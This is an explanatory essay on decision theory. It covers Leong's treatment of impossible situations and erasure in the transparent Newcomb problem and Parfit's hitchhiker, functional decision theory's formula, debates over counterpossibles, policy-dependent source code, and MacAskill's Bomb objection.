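Leong treats the problem statement as one of the agent's observations, as though an oracle had told Nora, the hitchhiker, that the driver is a perfect predictor. This matters because her response could depend on what she believes about the driver.

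Leong later named these relations. The town situation is *conditionally consistent* because Paula can be in it and Nora can't, which makes Paula *compatible* with it and Nora *incompatible*. Being left in the desert is also conditionally consistent, but only Nora is compatible with it. The start of the story isn't conditionally consistent, since both women can be in it.

For a compatible agent, the new question has the same answer as the old one. Paula pays in town, and she also pays on receiving the input that represents town. For Nora, only the new question has a usable answer, and that answer explains why she is incompatible. She gets no lift because of how she would respond to the input. It also makes sense of a promise never to pay in town, which commits Nora to a response to certain observations. She might even make those observations one day if she is wrong about the driver.

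Leong noted that different sequences of observations might lead to the same world and that an incompatible agent might respond to them differently, which could complicate the view. Suppose Nora would pay if she reached town by daylight but not at night. The driver's forecast would then depend on when she would arrive, which most versions of the story leave out. Some predictors may also admit only agents with a particular source code, whatever those agents would do. An agent's response to an input can't explain why such a predictor turns her away.

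After publishing the post, Leong reread the description of UDT and realised that UDT already assigns an output to every input, including inputs the agent could never receive. He concluded that his main contribution was to examine a part of UDT people usually overlook.

### Forgetting what the full box reveals

The predictor can use the input to work out what Ruth would do, but the input doesn't determine which outcomes to compare when judging her choice. Leong addresses this problem in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. If the predictor is perfect and Ruth sees the million, only one-boxing is consistent with what she sees, so "what should she do?" has a trivial answer on the most literal reading. To get a real decision problem, Leong changes the question slightly by erasing some of its information.

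Leong wants every alternative under comparison to be a consistent world, with a past that fits the choice. CDT's alternatives don't meet this standard. In his example, someone who betrays her partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma imagines cooperating instead. CDT has her imagine a person who is the betraying kind up to the moment of choice and then "magically" cooperates. Leong thinks this shortcut is usually harmless, because a consistent world with a different past would give the same payoffs. It fails in Newcomb's problem, where a different past would include a different prediction.

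To apply erasure to the transparent problem, Leong first erases what the agent is going to choose. He must also erase the fact that she sees the million, because it would reveal her choice. Two kinds of agent fit what is left. One sees a full box, takes it alone and gets $1,000,000, while the other sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. The first does better, so Leong endorses one-boxing. He still needs inputs to explain why the second agent's box is empty, since the predictor left it empty because of how she would respond to a full box, which she never sees.

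How much to erase isn't always obvious. Leong imagines that after the boxes the agent faces a second choice, between $1,000 and $2,000 if she took one box, or between nothing and $10 million if she took both. If he erases everything about how she decides, some one-boxers will take the smaller prize and others the larger, so one-boxing no longer has a single value. If he keeps the fact that she always takes the larger sum, that may be enough to work out her first choice too. He avoids this problem by comparing policies that cover the first choice and both versions of the second. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million, which earns $10,001,000, compared with at most $1,002,000 for a one-boxer.

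Leong suggested that if nobody can find information whose removal leaves several consistent alternatives, there is no decision problem to solve. But he came to doubt that erasing information was the right way to describe the transparent case. It had always felt shaky to him that Ruth should have to forget seeing the full box.

In a later post, Leong pointed out that a consistent alternative that includes a two-boxer must drop or weaken the assumption that she sees the million, the rule for filling box B, or the predictor's perfection. Most people, he thought, weaken "she sees the million" to "she sees the million, *or* the predictor simulates her seeing it". In one sense this is the same as erasing the assumption, because everybody already knew that the predictor considers her response. But it is easier to defend as a reading of the original problem than deleting a sentence from it. Leong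 concluded that one should ask which assumption to erase or relax, and that the answer depends on social convention and cannot be proved.

A commenter disagreed and wrote a short program in which an agent takes both boxes in the transparent problem without inconsistency. Leong objected that the program changed the problem, though he didn't claim that it contained a mistake. The usual problem is stated as "you see a full box", whereas the program represents "you or a simulation of you sees a full box". Leong accepted this change but wanted the commenter to justify it. He also rejected the idea that Ruth might *be* the simulation, since a predictor may need to copy only the part of her mind that makes decisions.

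### Sentences about one world and sentences about all of them

Leong then noticed an ambiguity in how people write these problems. Some sentences in a problem seem to hold in every alternative the agent considers, others only in the actual world, and many could be read either way.

He compares "Omega is a perfect predictor" (Omega is the usual name for the predictor on LessWrong) with a version in which a source that is never wrong tells the agent that Omega will predict her choice correctly. The first wording seems to mean that Omega would be right whatever the agent chose, while the second may mean only that Omega is right about the choice she actually makes. Similarly, "the first box always contains $1,000" seems to cover every alternative, but without "always" it is unclear whether it does. "The box in front of you contains $1 million" is also ambiguous. A longer version, which first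 gives both possible contents, nothing or $1 million, and then adds that this time the million is there, is not ambiguous in the same way. Its opening sentence would be pointless unless the setup described the alternatives as well as the actual case.

These readings make a large difference to what Ruth would get for taking both boxes:

- If the predictor is right in every alternative, but the box is full only in the actual world, then she gets $1,000.
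- If the box is full in every alternative, but the predictor is right only in the actual world, then she gets $1,001,000.
- If both hold in every alternative, then there is no alternative in which she takes both boxes, and she has nothing to decide.

Leong saw this as a possible criticism of his own approach. Perhaps nobody needs to erase anything, because readers can already tell from the text which sentences hold everywhere. Or perhaps the text is ambiguous, and the task is to decide how to read it.

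He admitted that it is puzzling for convention to play any part here, since what counts as a good decision surely isn't a matter of convention. The puzzle is smaller if convention settles only which problem a text poses, because two people who read the text differently may then give different advice without disagreeing about decision theory. But this can't resolve the whole dispute. In the closed-box problem, followers of CDT hold the contents of box B fixed even if the text says that the predictor would be right whatever the agent chose. Clearer wording won't resolve their disagreement with one-boxers about which alternatives matter.

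### Does the input bring the impossible situation back?

Leong had called it meaningless to ask what an agent does in an impossible situation, but meaningful to ask what she does with an input that represents one. The commenter who proposed removing the agent from the world thought this distinction was too sharp. If the input represents the situation, the commenter replied, then asking about the input is a way of reasoning about the situation, so the question about the situation might be confused and need tidying up, but it isn't meaningless.

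Leong conceded that the word may have been too strong, but he still wanted to distinguish situations from representations. Two impossible situations are the same because each logically implies the other, while two representations are the same only if their wording matches. So an agent can respond differently to "you are in town" and "both boxes are full", even if both are impossible for her. The commenter accepted that a technical distinction could be drawn. This part of the dispute is mostly about words, since both he and Leong let the driver use Nora's response.

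A rule for doubling numbers gives 14 for the number 7, even if nobody ever tries 7. If Nora's decisions follow a rule of this kind, the rule settles her response to the sight of the town. This is a reply to the objection that she has no response because a function nobody runs never returns anything.

The same commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that treating an observation only as an index for looking up an act in a table ignores the agent's understanding of what she sees. The commenter preferred to count impossible situations as real enough to contain an agent, and thought Leong's version was easier to describe but harder to reason with in unfamiliar cases.

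Leong replied that he uses the input as an index only for agents who are incompatible with the situation. He added that the index isn't arbitrary, because any compatible agent who makes those observations concludes that she is in town. Reasoning inside the impossible situation would require a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. Leong suspected that there are several such logics and saw no way to justify choosing one. He also doubted that every agent could reason in this way, though every agent takes inputs.

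This is a good defence of the driver's forecast. It is a weaker defence of Nora's reasoning, because her rule is so simple that she never has to think about where she is. Suppose she instead worked out the consequences of each act before choosing. When she received the label 2, she would have to recall that it stands for a town she has reached because a perfect driver foresaw that she would pay. If she also knew herself well enough to predict that she wouldn't pay, she would face the contradiction again. Leong's model guarantees that she would do something, but not that her reasoning would make sense.

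### Who has to forget?

A similar worry came up in the comments under *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, where one commenter asked Leong about the motto "decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent". The motto is also the title of a 2017 page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which concedes that nobody yet knows how to respect logical dependence in general, though people can do it in many simple cases.

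Leong found the motto either trivial or strange. Once he has erased enough to have several consistent alternatives, choosing the best is the same as avoiding the rest. Before that, only one outcome is consistent, and it seems odd to say that an agent makes the others inconsistent when they already were. If an agent is in a situation, that situation has to be consistent. At most, someone can write a program that nobody could put in that situation, because of how the program would respond to the matching input.

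The commenter answered with a story in which a predictor cooks dinner for the agent and serves only meals it predicts she will eat. If it serves her a pudding she dislikes, she can infer that she is going to eat it. She should refuse anyway, because a predictor that knows she refuses such meals will never serve them. (The story also needs an outcome for the case where there is nothing she would eat, perhaps that she gets no dinner.) In the commenter's view, her refusal literally makes the unwanted dinner inconsistent.

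The story also complicates the idea of an input. The sight of the pudding comes from outside, but the thought "I am going to eat this" comes from the agent's own reasoning and may make her give in. The commenter therefore thought that "input" was the wrong boundary to use. Leong replied that inputs and erasure should be used together. In many problems, once he has erased the right information, a table of inputs and outputs contains everything that matters about the agent.

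That leaves open what the right information is. The commenter thought the answer could vary in so many ways that erasure hardly simplified the problem. Leong admitted that he hadn't spent much time on it and said the approach was at a very early stage. He also objected to reasoning from inconsistent acts because, even given a complete description of a world and an agent, it is unclear which of all the inconsistent acts should count as her options. The commenter didn't find this worrying, because a decision procedure comes with a list of outputs to consider. A robot, for example, has a definite set of possible movements, even if it can predict which one it will make. Leong answered that some agents take shortcuts and never consider an act they should have, and he wanted to be able to criticise them for it.

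By this point the two were working on different problems. Leong wanted a standard that an outside observer could use to judge whether an agent had chosen well, and such an observer can easily ignore the fact that box B is full. The commenter wanted to know how the agent herself should choose when she can see that the box is full and has enough information to infer her own act. They ended up treating this as a disagreement about what to investigate first, though the commenter still suspected that an outside view would build in assumptions that someone would later have to discard. The suspicion seems fair in Ruth's case. An observer's list of consistent alternatives can show that one-boxers end up richer, but Ruth can't use it to choose until she has a reason to set aside what she sees.

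## Reasoning about logically impossible alternatives, and two ways to avoid it

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, gives Ruth a reason to set aside what she sees. They treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as input and returns an act. The predictor has worked out what Ruth's function would return if she saw a full box, and she is now working out the same thing. Under FDT, she chooses as if she were setting the output of both calculations. If that output is "take both", the predictor has probably left box B empty.

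One difficulty is that a function that returns "take one" for a given input could not have returned anything else, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been anything but 7336. So an agent whose function returns "take one" can consider two-boxing only by asking what would follow if a piece of mathematics had come out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares accept conditionals of this kind, called counterpossibles. Two other proposals try to avoid them. One denies that there is any fact about what would have happened, and the other holds that an agent who acted differently would have been running different code.

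### Two calculators

If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048, someone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, although neither affects the other. She can't be certain, because a cosmic ray might have hit a circuit. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both calculators *subjunctively depend* on the same function. An agent and a good predictor are related in the same way, and a less accurate predictor is like a calculator that sometimes makes mistakes.

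The agreement doesn't require a shared cause. All calculators on Earth have some history in common, but calculators at opposite ends of the universe would also agree, even if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic separately. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, if a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her notes depend on the sum too. Coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

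When an agent who follows FDT imagines acting differently, she changes only what subjunctively depends on her function's output. A follower of EDT also changes whatever her action would be evidence of. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A follower of EDT refrains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on her function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless recommend dropping this example, because if everyone who followed EDT refrained, smoking and the lesion would not be correlated among them.

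They prefer a case called *XOR blackmail*. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. She then receives a letter asking for $1,000 from an honest but greedy predictor, which has found out whether the rumour is true. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't.

Given the letter, paying would mean that the house is sound, so a follower of EDT pays. But her response affects only when the letter comes. Someone who pays gets it when she has no termites, and someone who refuses gets it when she does. If p is the probability of termites, the two policies have these expected costs:

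- Pay on receiving the letter: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.
- Refuse on receiving the letter: p × $1,000,000.

A follower of FDT therefore refuses. She accepts that the letter's arrival depends on her policy, but she holds fixed whether there are termites.

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by a formula that comes to this:

```
FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E( V | do( "FDT(P, G, x)" = a ) )
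```

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is what the agent has observed.
- P is the set of probabilities she starts from. They cover the results of calculations as well as ordinary facts, so P includes a variable for 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336.
- G is a diagram of arrows showing what depends on what, whether by causation or by logic.
- a is one of the acts open to her.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value.
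- "FDT(P, G, x)", in quotation marks, is a variable in her model of the world. It stands for the output of her own decision procedure when she has these beliefs and has observed x. Without quotation marks, FDT(P, G, x) is the act that the procedure actually returns.
- do( ) is an operation devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets a variable to a chosen value, follows the arrows leading out of it, recalculates whatever they reach and leaves everything else alone.

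The agent's model includes a variable for the result of the calculation she is doing. This circularity is harmless because she can refer to the result without knowing what it is.

Under the matching formula for CDT, the agent maximises E( V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ). A follower of CDT changes her physical act, which has no arrow to the prediction, whereas a follower of FDT changes the output of her procedure, which has arrows to both the act and the prediction. When a follower of CDT sees that box B is full, she also discards every possibility in which it is empty. A follower of FDT instead uses the observation to pick which variable to change. Her model has one variable for her response to a full box and another for her response to an empty one, and on seeing a full box she changes the former without ruling out that the box is empty.

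Fiona is Yudkowsky and Soares's name for an agent who follows this formula exactly. Suppose she sees a full box in the transparent problem, the predictor is 99% accurate, and q is the probability that she would take both boxes if box B were empty. Her sums are:

- Output "take one": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + q × $10.
- Output "take both": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + q × $990.

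Fiona takes one box, whatever q is. If q is 1, the totals are $990,010 and $11,000, the same as the values of the corresponding policies under UDT. (In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, agents choose whole policies, as they do under UDT.) When Fiona imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the box would probably be empty, although she is looking at a full one.

### Paying the driver

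FDT gives a different answer from both CDT and EDT in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT take their arrival as given and keep the money, so a driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert.

Fiona asks what her procedure should return for the sight of the city. The driver read the answer in her face, so she lets the lift vary with it. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures for this problem, the expected losses are:

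- Output "pay": 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.
- Output "don't pay": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

So she pays the driver. Many philosophers would do the same but take both boxes in the transparent problem, although Yudkowsky and Soares consider paying exactly equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind. They suspect that the wording explains the difference, because the transparent problem makes readers picture a pile of money, while the other story makes them picture a death in the desert and a debt to the person who prevented it.

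They offer three arguments for acting as Fiona does. First, followers of CDT and EDT would commit to one-boxing if they had advance notice, and an agent who predictably acts as if she had committed does just as well without having to do so. Second, a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before entering the room, because seeing the contents of box B will make her worse off, and it is odd for a rational agent to fear accurate information. The third and most important argument is that agents like Fiona end up with more money.

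Some causal decision theorists accept these facts and still two-box. They think it can be rational to want to become a different kind of agent before the prediction and rational to take both boxes after it. The arguments show that it pays to be predictable in Fiona's way, but a critic can still deny that this settles what to do in front of a full box. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, reports the common reaction that one-boxing in front of a full box gives up money. Critics have sharpened this objection with cases such as Bomb (see "The view that what the agent is told stays fixed").

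### What is missing from the theory

The formula works only if the agent already has the diagram G. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operation that takes any sentence of logic or mathematics and describes how the world would look if it were true. An agent could then work out, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operation, so they assume that someone has supplied a diagram that correctly shows how changing one logical fact would change the others.

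Pearl worked out how to infer a causal diagram from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure that Pearl's framework can be extended to cover it. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, FDT. Some supporters hope for an evidential version, in which the agent conditions on her function's output instead of intervening on it. That would require probabilities conditional on logically false sentences, and nobody has defined such probabilities either.

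Logical counterfactuals are harder to reason about than causal ones. To judge whether the floor would have been dry if a vase had not broken, a reasoner must first drop her belief that the vase broke. Otherwise she would believe both that it broke and that it didn't, and from that contradiction she could prove anything. She has some choice about what else to drop, but she can reach a consistent set of beliefs. Suppose she instead wants to know what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Dropping her belief that the sum is 7336 is not enough, because she can work it out again from the rest of arithmetic. She would have to give up some of that too, and it isn't obvious how much.

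Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical difficulty, not a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. People also notice when someone is predicting them and think sensibly about the consequences. An agent who follows FDT needs to know only how a predictor would have responded to a different output, so she needs no general theory of the impossible. They are right that the theory needs little in simple cases. But the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, and the theory may have to work for an agent who already knows what her function returns.

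Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT involves a strange supposition of its own, in which the agent's body takes both boxes while her decision function still returns "take one". They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while the sum is still 7336. Not everyone will find the comparison troubling, because mathematics doesn't rule out a calculator malfunctioning or a hand slipping.

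### If every counterpossible is true

Many philosophers hold the orthodox view that all counterpossibles are true, which would make their truth values useless. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends this view with a short argument. Whether B would hold if A held depends on what happens in the possible worlds where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the choice of B makes no difference. All conditionals with an impossible "if" clause therefore have the same truth value. One of them is "if A held, A would hold", which has to be true, so they are all true.

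He also argues, more simply, that if A could not hold without B, then A would not hold without B. An impossibility could not hold at all, so it could not hold without B, whatever B is.

The results can sound wrong. Nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, so on this view it is true that if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared it, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. It is also true that if he had, they would not have cared. Most people want to call the first sentence false. Williamson attributes this to a rule of thumb for judging conditionals, which usually works but misleads them here.

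FDT would not work under the orthodox view. Suppose the predictor is perfect and Fiona's function returns "take one". It would be true that if the function returned "take both", she would get $1,000, and also true that she would get $1,001,000, so she has no single payoff to compare with her $1,000,000. If she multiplies each payoff by the probability that it would follow and adds the results, she wrongly ranks taking both boxes above taking one. All four payoffs would follow for certain, so taking both scores $1,001,000 + $1,000,000 + $1,000 + $0 = $2,002,000, which is more than the boxes can hold, while taking one scores $1,000,000. For an agent whose function returns "take both", the same error inflates the value of taking one. An agent unsure of her own output would make a smaller error of the same kind.

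So anyone who wants to keep FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it must reject orthodoxy about these conditionals. Other philosophers have had to do the same. Williamson describes some who think numbers don't and couldn't exist, but who still want to use mathematics. They ask what would be true of the physical world if there were numbers. On the orthodox view, every claim about the physical world is a correct answer, so the question is useless for physics.

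Williamson is mainly concerned with conditionals about how things could have been, not with what someone can rule out given what she knows, which leaves room for a weaker reading. *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals*, a LessWrong proposal, accepts a logical counterfactual for an agent if she does not explicitly know it to be false. On this reading, Fiona can consider both outputs before she has decided, but not once she has worked out what her function returns.

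### Different function, or different output?

Kocurek favours CDT, but he thinks FDT can survive this objection. He first asks whether the theory needs counterpossibles at all. The sentence "the number of planets could have been nine" is true if it means that there could have been one more planet, and false if it means that the number eight could have been nine. The phrase "Ruth's decision function" is ambiguous in the same way. It can refer to the function she actually has, which could not have returned anything else, or to whatever function she has in the situation under discussion. On the second reading, a different output is possible, because she could have been a person who decides differently.

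Kocurek argues that the second reading already gives the results that followers of FDT want in the standard cases. It also suits most people better, since they don't know which function describes how they decide. The counterpossible becomes unavoidable only if the agent is certain that she would have the same function whatever it returned. A person might become that certain after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by being totally convinced that one decision theory is right. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is a more natural example.

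Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar change and decided that it wouldn't help. Suppose the agent asks what would happen if she used some other function. They say she must still imagine her real function behaving like the other one, because her real function is the one the predictor has predicted.

Whether they are right depends on what the prediction tracks. If the predictor examined Ruth's brain, then a Ruth with a different function would have had a different brain, and the predictor would have seen the difference, all without anything impossible happening. But if her counterpart is at the far end of the universe and computes the same function by coincidence, it would still be using the old function had Ruth used a different one, just as replacing one of the two calculators would leave the other showing 7336. Kocurek's reading therefore works well where the predictor has studied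 the agent, and less well for the purely logical dependence that FDT was also meant to capture.

For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek lists three kinds of theory on which some of these conditionals are false:

- Similarity accounts add impossible worlds to the possible ones. They judge a conditional by the impossible worlds most like the actual one.
- Grounding accounts extend causal diagrams to facts that could not have been otherwise. FDT's diagram G is an obvious candidate for this treatment.
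- Counterconventional accounts let the reasoner reinterpret the words in the "if" clause, so that she never has to describe an impossible world.

Schwarz objects that probabilities might stop making sense under an impossible supposition. An agent who supposes that A is both true and not true should give both A and "not A" a probability of 1, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the objection confuses two uses of "not". The agent may use the word oddly inside her supposition, so that she accepts both sentences. The theorist describing her uses it in the ordinary way. He can still say that each of her sentences is either accepted or not accepted, and his probabilities add up correctly.

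This answers Schwarz, but Fiona still doesn't know what to put in her sum. Kocurek would have her reinterpret the "if" clause in ways that make it true, then check whether the rest of the conditional holds. Many reinterpretations are available, and context has to determine which are reasonable. He admits that the problem "lingers", though he thinks there is now a method for working on it.

### The robot that reads its own code

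The hardest case for these conditionals is an agent that knows exactly how it works. Suppose a robot learns that it is running program A. It comes to a fork in a corridor, believes it can go either way, and goes left. Later it runs a copy of A on everything it had observed up to the fork. The copy returns "left", but the robot still wants to say it could have gone right.

In such a world, if the robot is still running A, then A returns "right". But A is a fixed calculation, and anyone in that world could run it and get "left". The world therefore contains a contradiction, and by the principle of explosion, every statement is true in it. A robot with little computing power might never find the contradiction, but a more powerful robot would, making it less able to reason about the path it didn't take.

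*Counterfactual nonrealism* avoids the impossible world by denying that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had gone right. On this view, there is only the series of things the robot saw and did, and a time when it didn't know how the series would continue. During that time, the robot could choose as Nesov's agent does, by proving ordinary logical conditionals about what each act would earn. Once the robot knows that it goes left, all statements beginning "if I go right" become trivially true, and it no longer needs them.

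This makes it hard to judge anyone else's decision. Someone who has already run A knows that the robot goes left, so for her it is trivially true both that going right would win the robot a fortune and that it would win nothing. Her knowledge leaves her with no alternatives to compare, which is a problem for the reply that her view is closer to the truth than that of someone who knows less. A robot that becomes certain of its own act too early has the same problem and may choose badly as a result (see "Whether the dependence can be derived without false results").

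Ordinary logical conditionals also give wrong results for plans that depend on an observation. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of having won a prize, and if she has won, she is equally likely to dance or stay still. She considers the plan "if I have won, I dance". As a logical conditional, it is false only if she has won and stays still, which has a probability of 25%. Conditioning on the plan removes that case, leaving 25% for winning and dancing and 50% for not winning. Her chance of having won therefore drops from 50% to one in three, even though the plan is only about how she would celebrate.

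A nonrealist can say that she should wait until she knows whether she has won and then decide whether to dance. This works, but it commits her to treating her observations as settled. In counterfactual mugging, she will refuse to pay after seeing tails, although before the toss she would have wanted to be someone who pays.

She could instead describe her plan as a function that returns "dance" when given the input "won". This avoids the faulty arithmetic, but it assumes there is a fact about how she would respond to an input she may never receive. A strict nonrealist denies that such facts exist. If the coin in counterfactual mugging lands heads, the strict nonrealist will say only that the predictor used some method to work out what the agent would have done on tails, and that no method was the correct one. A milder nonrealist can allow that running a program on an unused input has a definite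 result. Leong's account of the hitchhiker needs at least this assumption, since the driver has to find out how Nora responds to a town she never reaches.

### Different act, different code

On another account, called *policy-dependent source code*, the robot's mistake was to hold its code fixed when it considered a different policy. One program can't produce two different policies. If the robot's policy had been to go right when it read that it runs A, it would have been running some other program, B, and would have read B instead. This alternative is consistent because the robot's code differs along with its behavior.

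It treats the robot's code the way UDT treats Ruth's full box, which she would never have seen if her policy were to take both. The code a robot finds when it looks inside itself depends on its whole policy, including how it would act after looking. People overlook this kind of dependence because they assume that what an agent has seen so far can depend only on what she has done so far, which is nearly always true. The robot also can't prove absurd things about going right from the fact that A returns "left", since a robot that went right would not be running A.

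If the robot had been running B, its programmers would have written B, and something would have led them to do so. Supporters of the view accept this and trace the differences back to a chance event, a different starting state of the universe, or even different laws of nature.

Philosophers debate a similar issue about ordinary choices in a deterministic world. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* explains that it is natural to think that if someone had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the universe would still have begun the same way. These two ideas seem incompatible, and giving up either is widely thought to cause trouble for CDT. Gallow tries to keep both, though the post expresses doubt that he succeeds. Supporters of policy-dependent code are more willing to accept that the past would have been different.

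They also have to say which program B is, since many programs would go right at the fork. The obvious choice is a copy of A with a single exception for this fork, which keeps the imagined world as close as possible to the real one. But something must have put the exception there, and someone else in the story might treat a program with such an exception differently. Supporters reply that in most decisions it doesn't matter which B the robot imagines, but they concede that the theory is incomplete.

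### The luckier self

One critic doubts that consistent worlds are the right ones to consult. Suppose the robot repeatedly comes to the same fork. Going left always earns ten points and going right always earns five, so it should soon learn to go left. But to evaluate going right, it must imagine a world in which its program goes right despite all this experience. The most plausible such world may be very different from the real one, and going right might earn a hundred points there.

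The critic makes this more precise by imagining a series of alternative selves, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Self number N behaves like the robot, except that it goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. Each self lives in whatever world would have produced its program. These worlds vary, and perhaps one in ten is far better than anything the real robot can achieve. So some self numbered around 10 probably lives in one of these far better worlds.

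Suppose it is exactly number 10. If the real robot goes left for the first ten turns, it reaches the point at which the lucky self would go right. Going left again would prove that it isn't the lucky self, while going right would leave that possibility open. So it goes right until it has done so on more than a tenth of its turns, then goes left until the share falls to a tenth again. It never settles on going left, although it has repeatedly seen that left pays more. At that rate it earns about 95 points every ten turns instead of 100, a small loss that it accepts only to avoid learning that it isn't the lucky self.

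A defender of policy-dependent code answers that the rival approach, FDT, is stranger because the robot has to imagine that a program designed to earn as many points as possible goes right when left earns more. Surely, the defender argues, it is easier to imagine a program that has a different goal or doesn't maximise anything. The critic can grant that a world in which the robot has other goals may be easier to believe in, and still object that how pleasant that world is has no bearing on what the path on the right is worth here.

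The defender conceded that the case looks much like the smoking lesion, and expected policy-dependent code to have a lot in common with EDT. By the end of the exchange, the critic found the idea more plausible but still thought it would fail on this example. The critic also acknowledged that nobody had specified the robot's reasoning precisely enough to be sure. The idea's main proponent has since said that it works less well than she first thought.

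Ruth has one advantage over the robot, because the setup of the transparent problem includes a rule that connects the contents of box B to her policy. To find out what two-boxing would get her, she can apply the rule and hold everything else fixed. She does not need to ask what sort of universe would have produced a Ruth who takes both boxes. The robot has no such rule for its code, so it must either guess what else would have been different or be given the kind of diagram that Yudkowsky and Soares do not yet know how to draw.

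## The view that what the agent is told stays fixed

The simplest answer to Ruth's problem reads the setup literally. What it states about the boxes stays true whichever act she considers, and she judges each act by what it would get her given those contents. She sees $1,000,000 in box B and $1,000 in the other box, and nothing she does now can make any of it disappear. On this reading, she should take both boxes, because she would leave with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

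Two-boxing is harder to defend when box B is closed. Two-boxers say the agent should do what a friend who could see inside would advise, and one-boxers disagree. When the box is open, the agent has the friend's information herself. Even a follower of EDT then takes both boxes, because she can already see whether the million dollars is there and neither act gives her further evidence about it.

People who would still leave the $1,000 behind often have a commitment in mind. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were following EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with both boxes open. They were thinking about how useful it would be to commit to one-boxing. Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an agent who hears about the problem before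 the prediction should bind herself to one-boxing if she can. But binding turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan, so she no longer decides anything when she reaches the boxes. In his view, a rational agent might end up one-boxing, but she can't rationally decide to do it.

Followers of FDT don't need an automaton, because they deliberately choose what a commitment would have made them do. FDT's supporters argue that such agents end up richer. Schwarz answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the closed-box problem, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she worked out that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, including followers of FDT. Those who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000, and those who would two-box get $1,001,000.

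A commenter replied that the original problem resembles everyday life, where people trust those who seem trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz doubted that the resemblance is so close, because real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other. Either way, how common each kind of demon is doesn't determine what Ruth should do with the boxes in front of her.

### A bomb in the left box

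In 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill described a case in which an agent could die if she ignores what she can plainly see. She must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that she would take the right one. It made its prediction by simulating her, and it errs only once in a trillion trillion times. It also left a note explaining that it expected her to take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect or later predictor to impress.

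Assume that the simulated agent also saw a bomb, and that the real agent knows she isn't the simulation. A follower of FDT asks what her procedure should return for the sight of a bomb on the left. The simulation almost certainly returned the same answer, so she lets the presence of the bomb vary with it. If losing D dollars would be as bad for her as burning to death, the expected costs are roughly:

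- Output "left": D divided by a trillion trillion.
- Output "right": $100.

If D is a trillion dollars, the expected cost of "left" is a trillionth of a dollar. She should pay the $100 only if D is more than $100 trillion trillion. So under FDT, she takes the box with the bomb in it.

MacAskill and other critics find this absurd. The agent can see the bomb and knows that she will die painfully if she takes the left box, but will live and lose only $100 if she takes the right one. The predictor's accuracy doesn't help her, because if she takes the left box, this will be the one forecast in a trillion trillion that is wrong.

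Defenders of FDT reply that the critics are counting too few cases. Out of a trillion trillion agents who would take the left box even on seeing a bomb there, about one sees a bomb and burns. The rest find the left box empty, take it and pay nothing. If the agents would all take the right box on seeing a bomb, nearly all of them see one and pay $100. Before the forecast, anyone would therefore rather be an agent who takes the left box.

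This makes Bomb a better test of the literal reading than Ruth's million. With a perfect predictor, one-boxers can say that the description is impossible for someone who would take both boxes. But MacAskill's predictor can err, so an agent who would take the left box could still find a bomb in it.

In an online argument about the case, a critic of FDT kept asking what would physically happen to an agent who sees the bomb and takes the left box. One defender said she would live and pay nothing, because the bomb was never there. Another said she would take the left box with the bomb, and it would always have been empty. The critic called this absurd, since the bomb is there by stipulation. The first defender replied that the setup was contradictory, because it also implies there is no bomb if she takes the left box.

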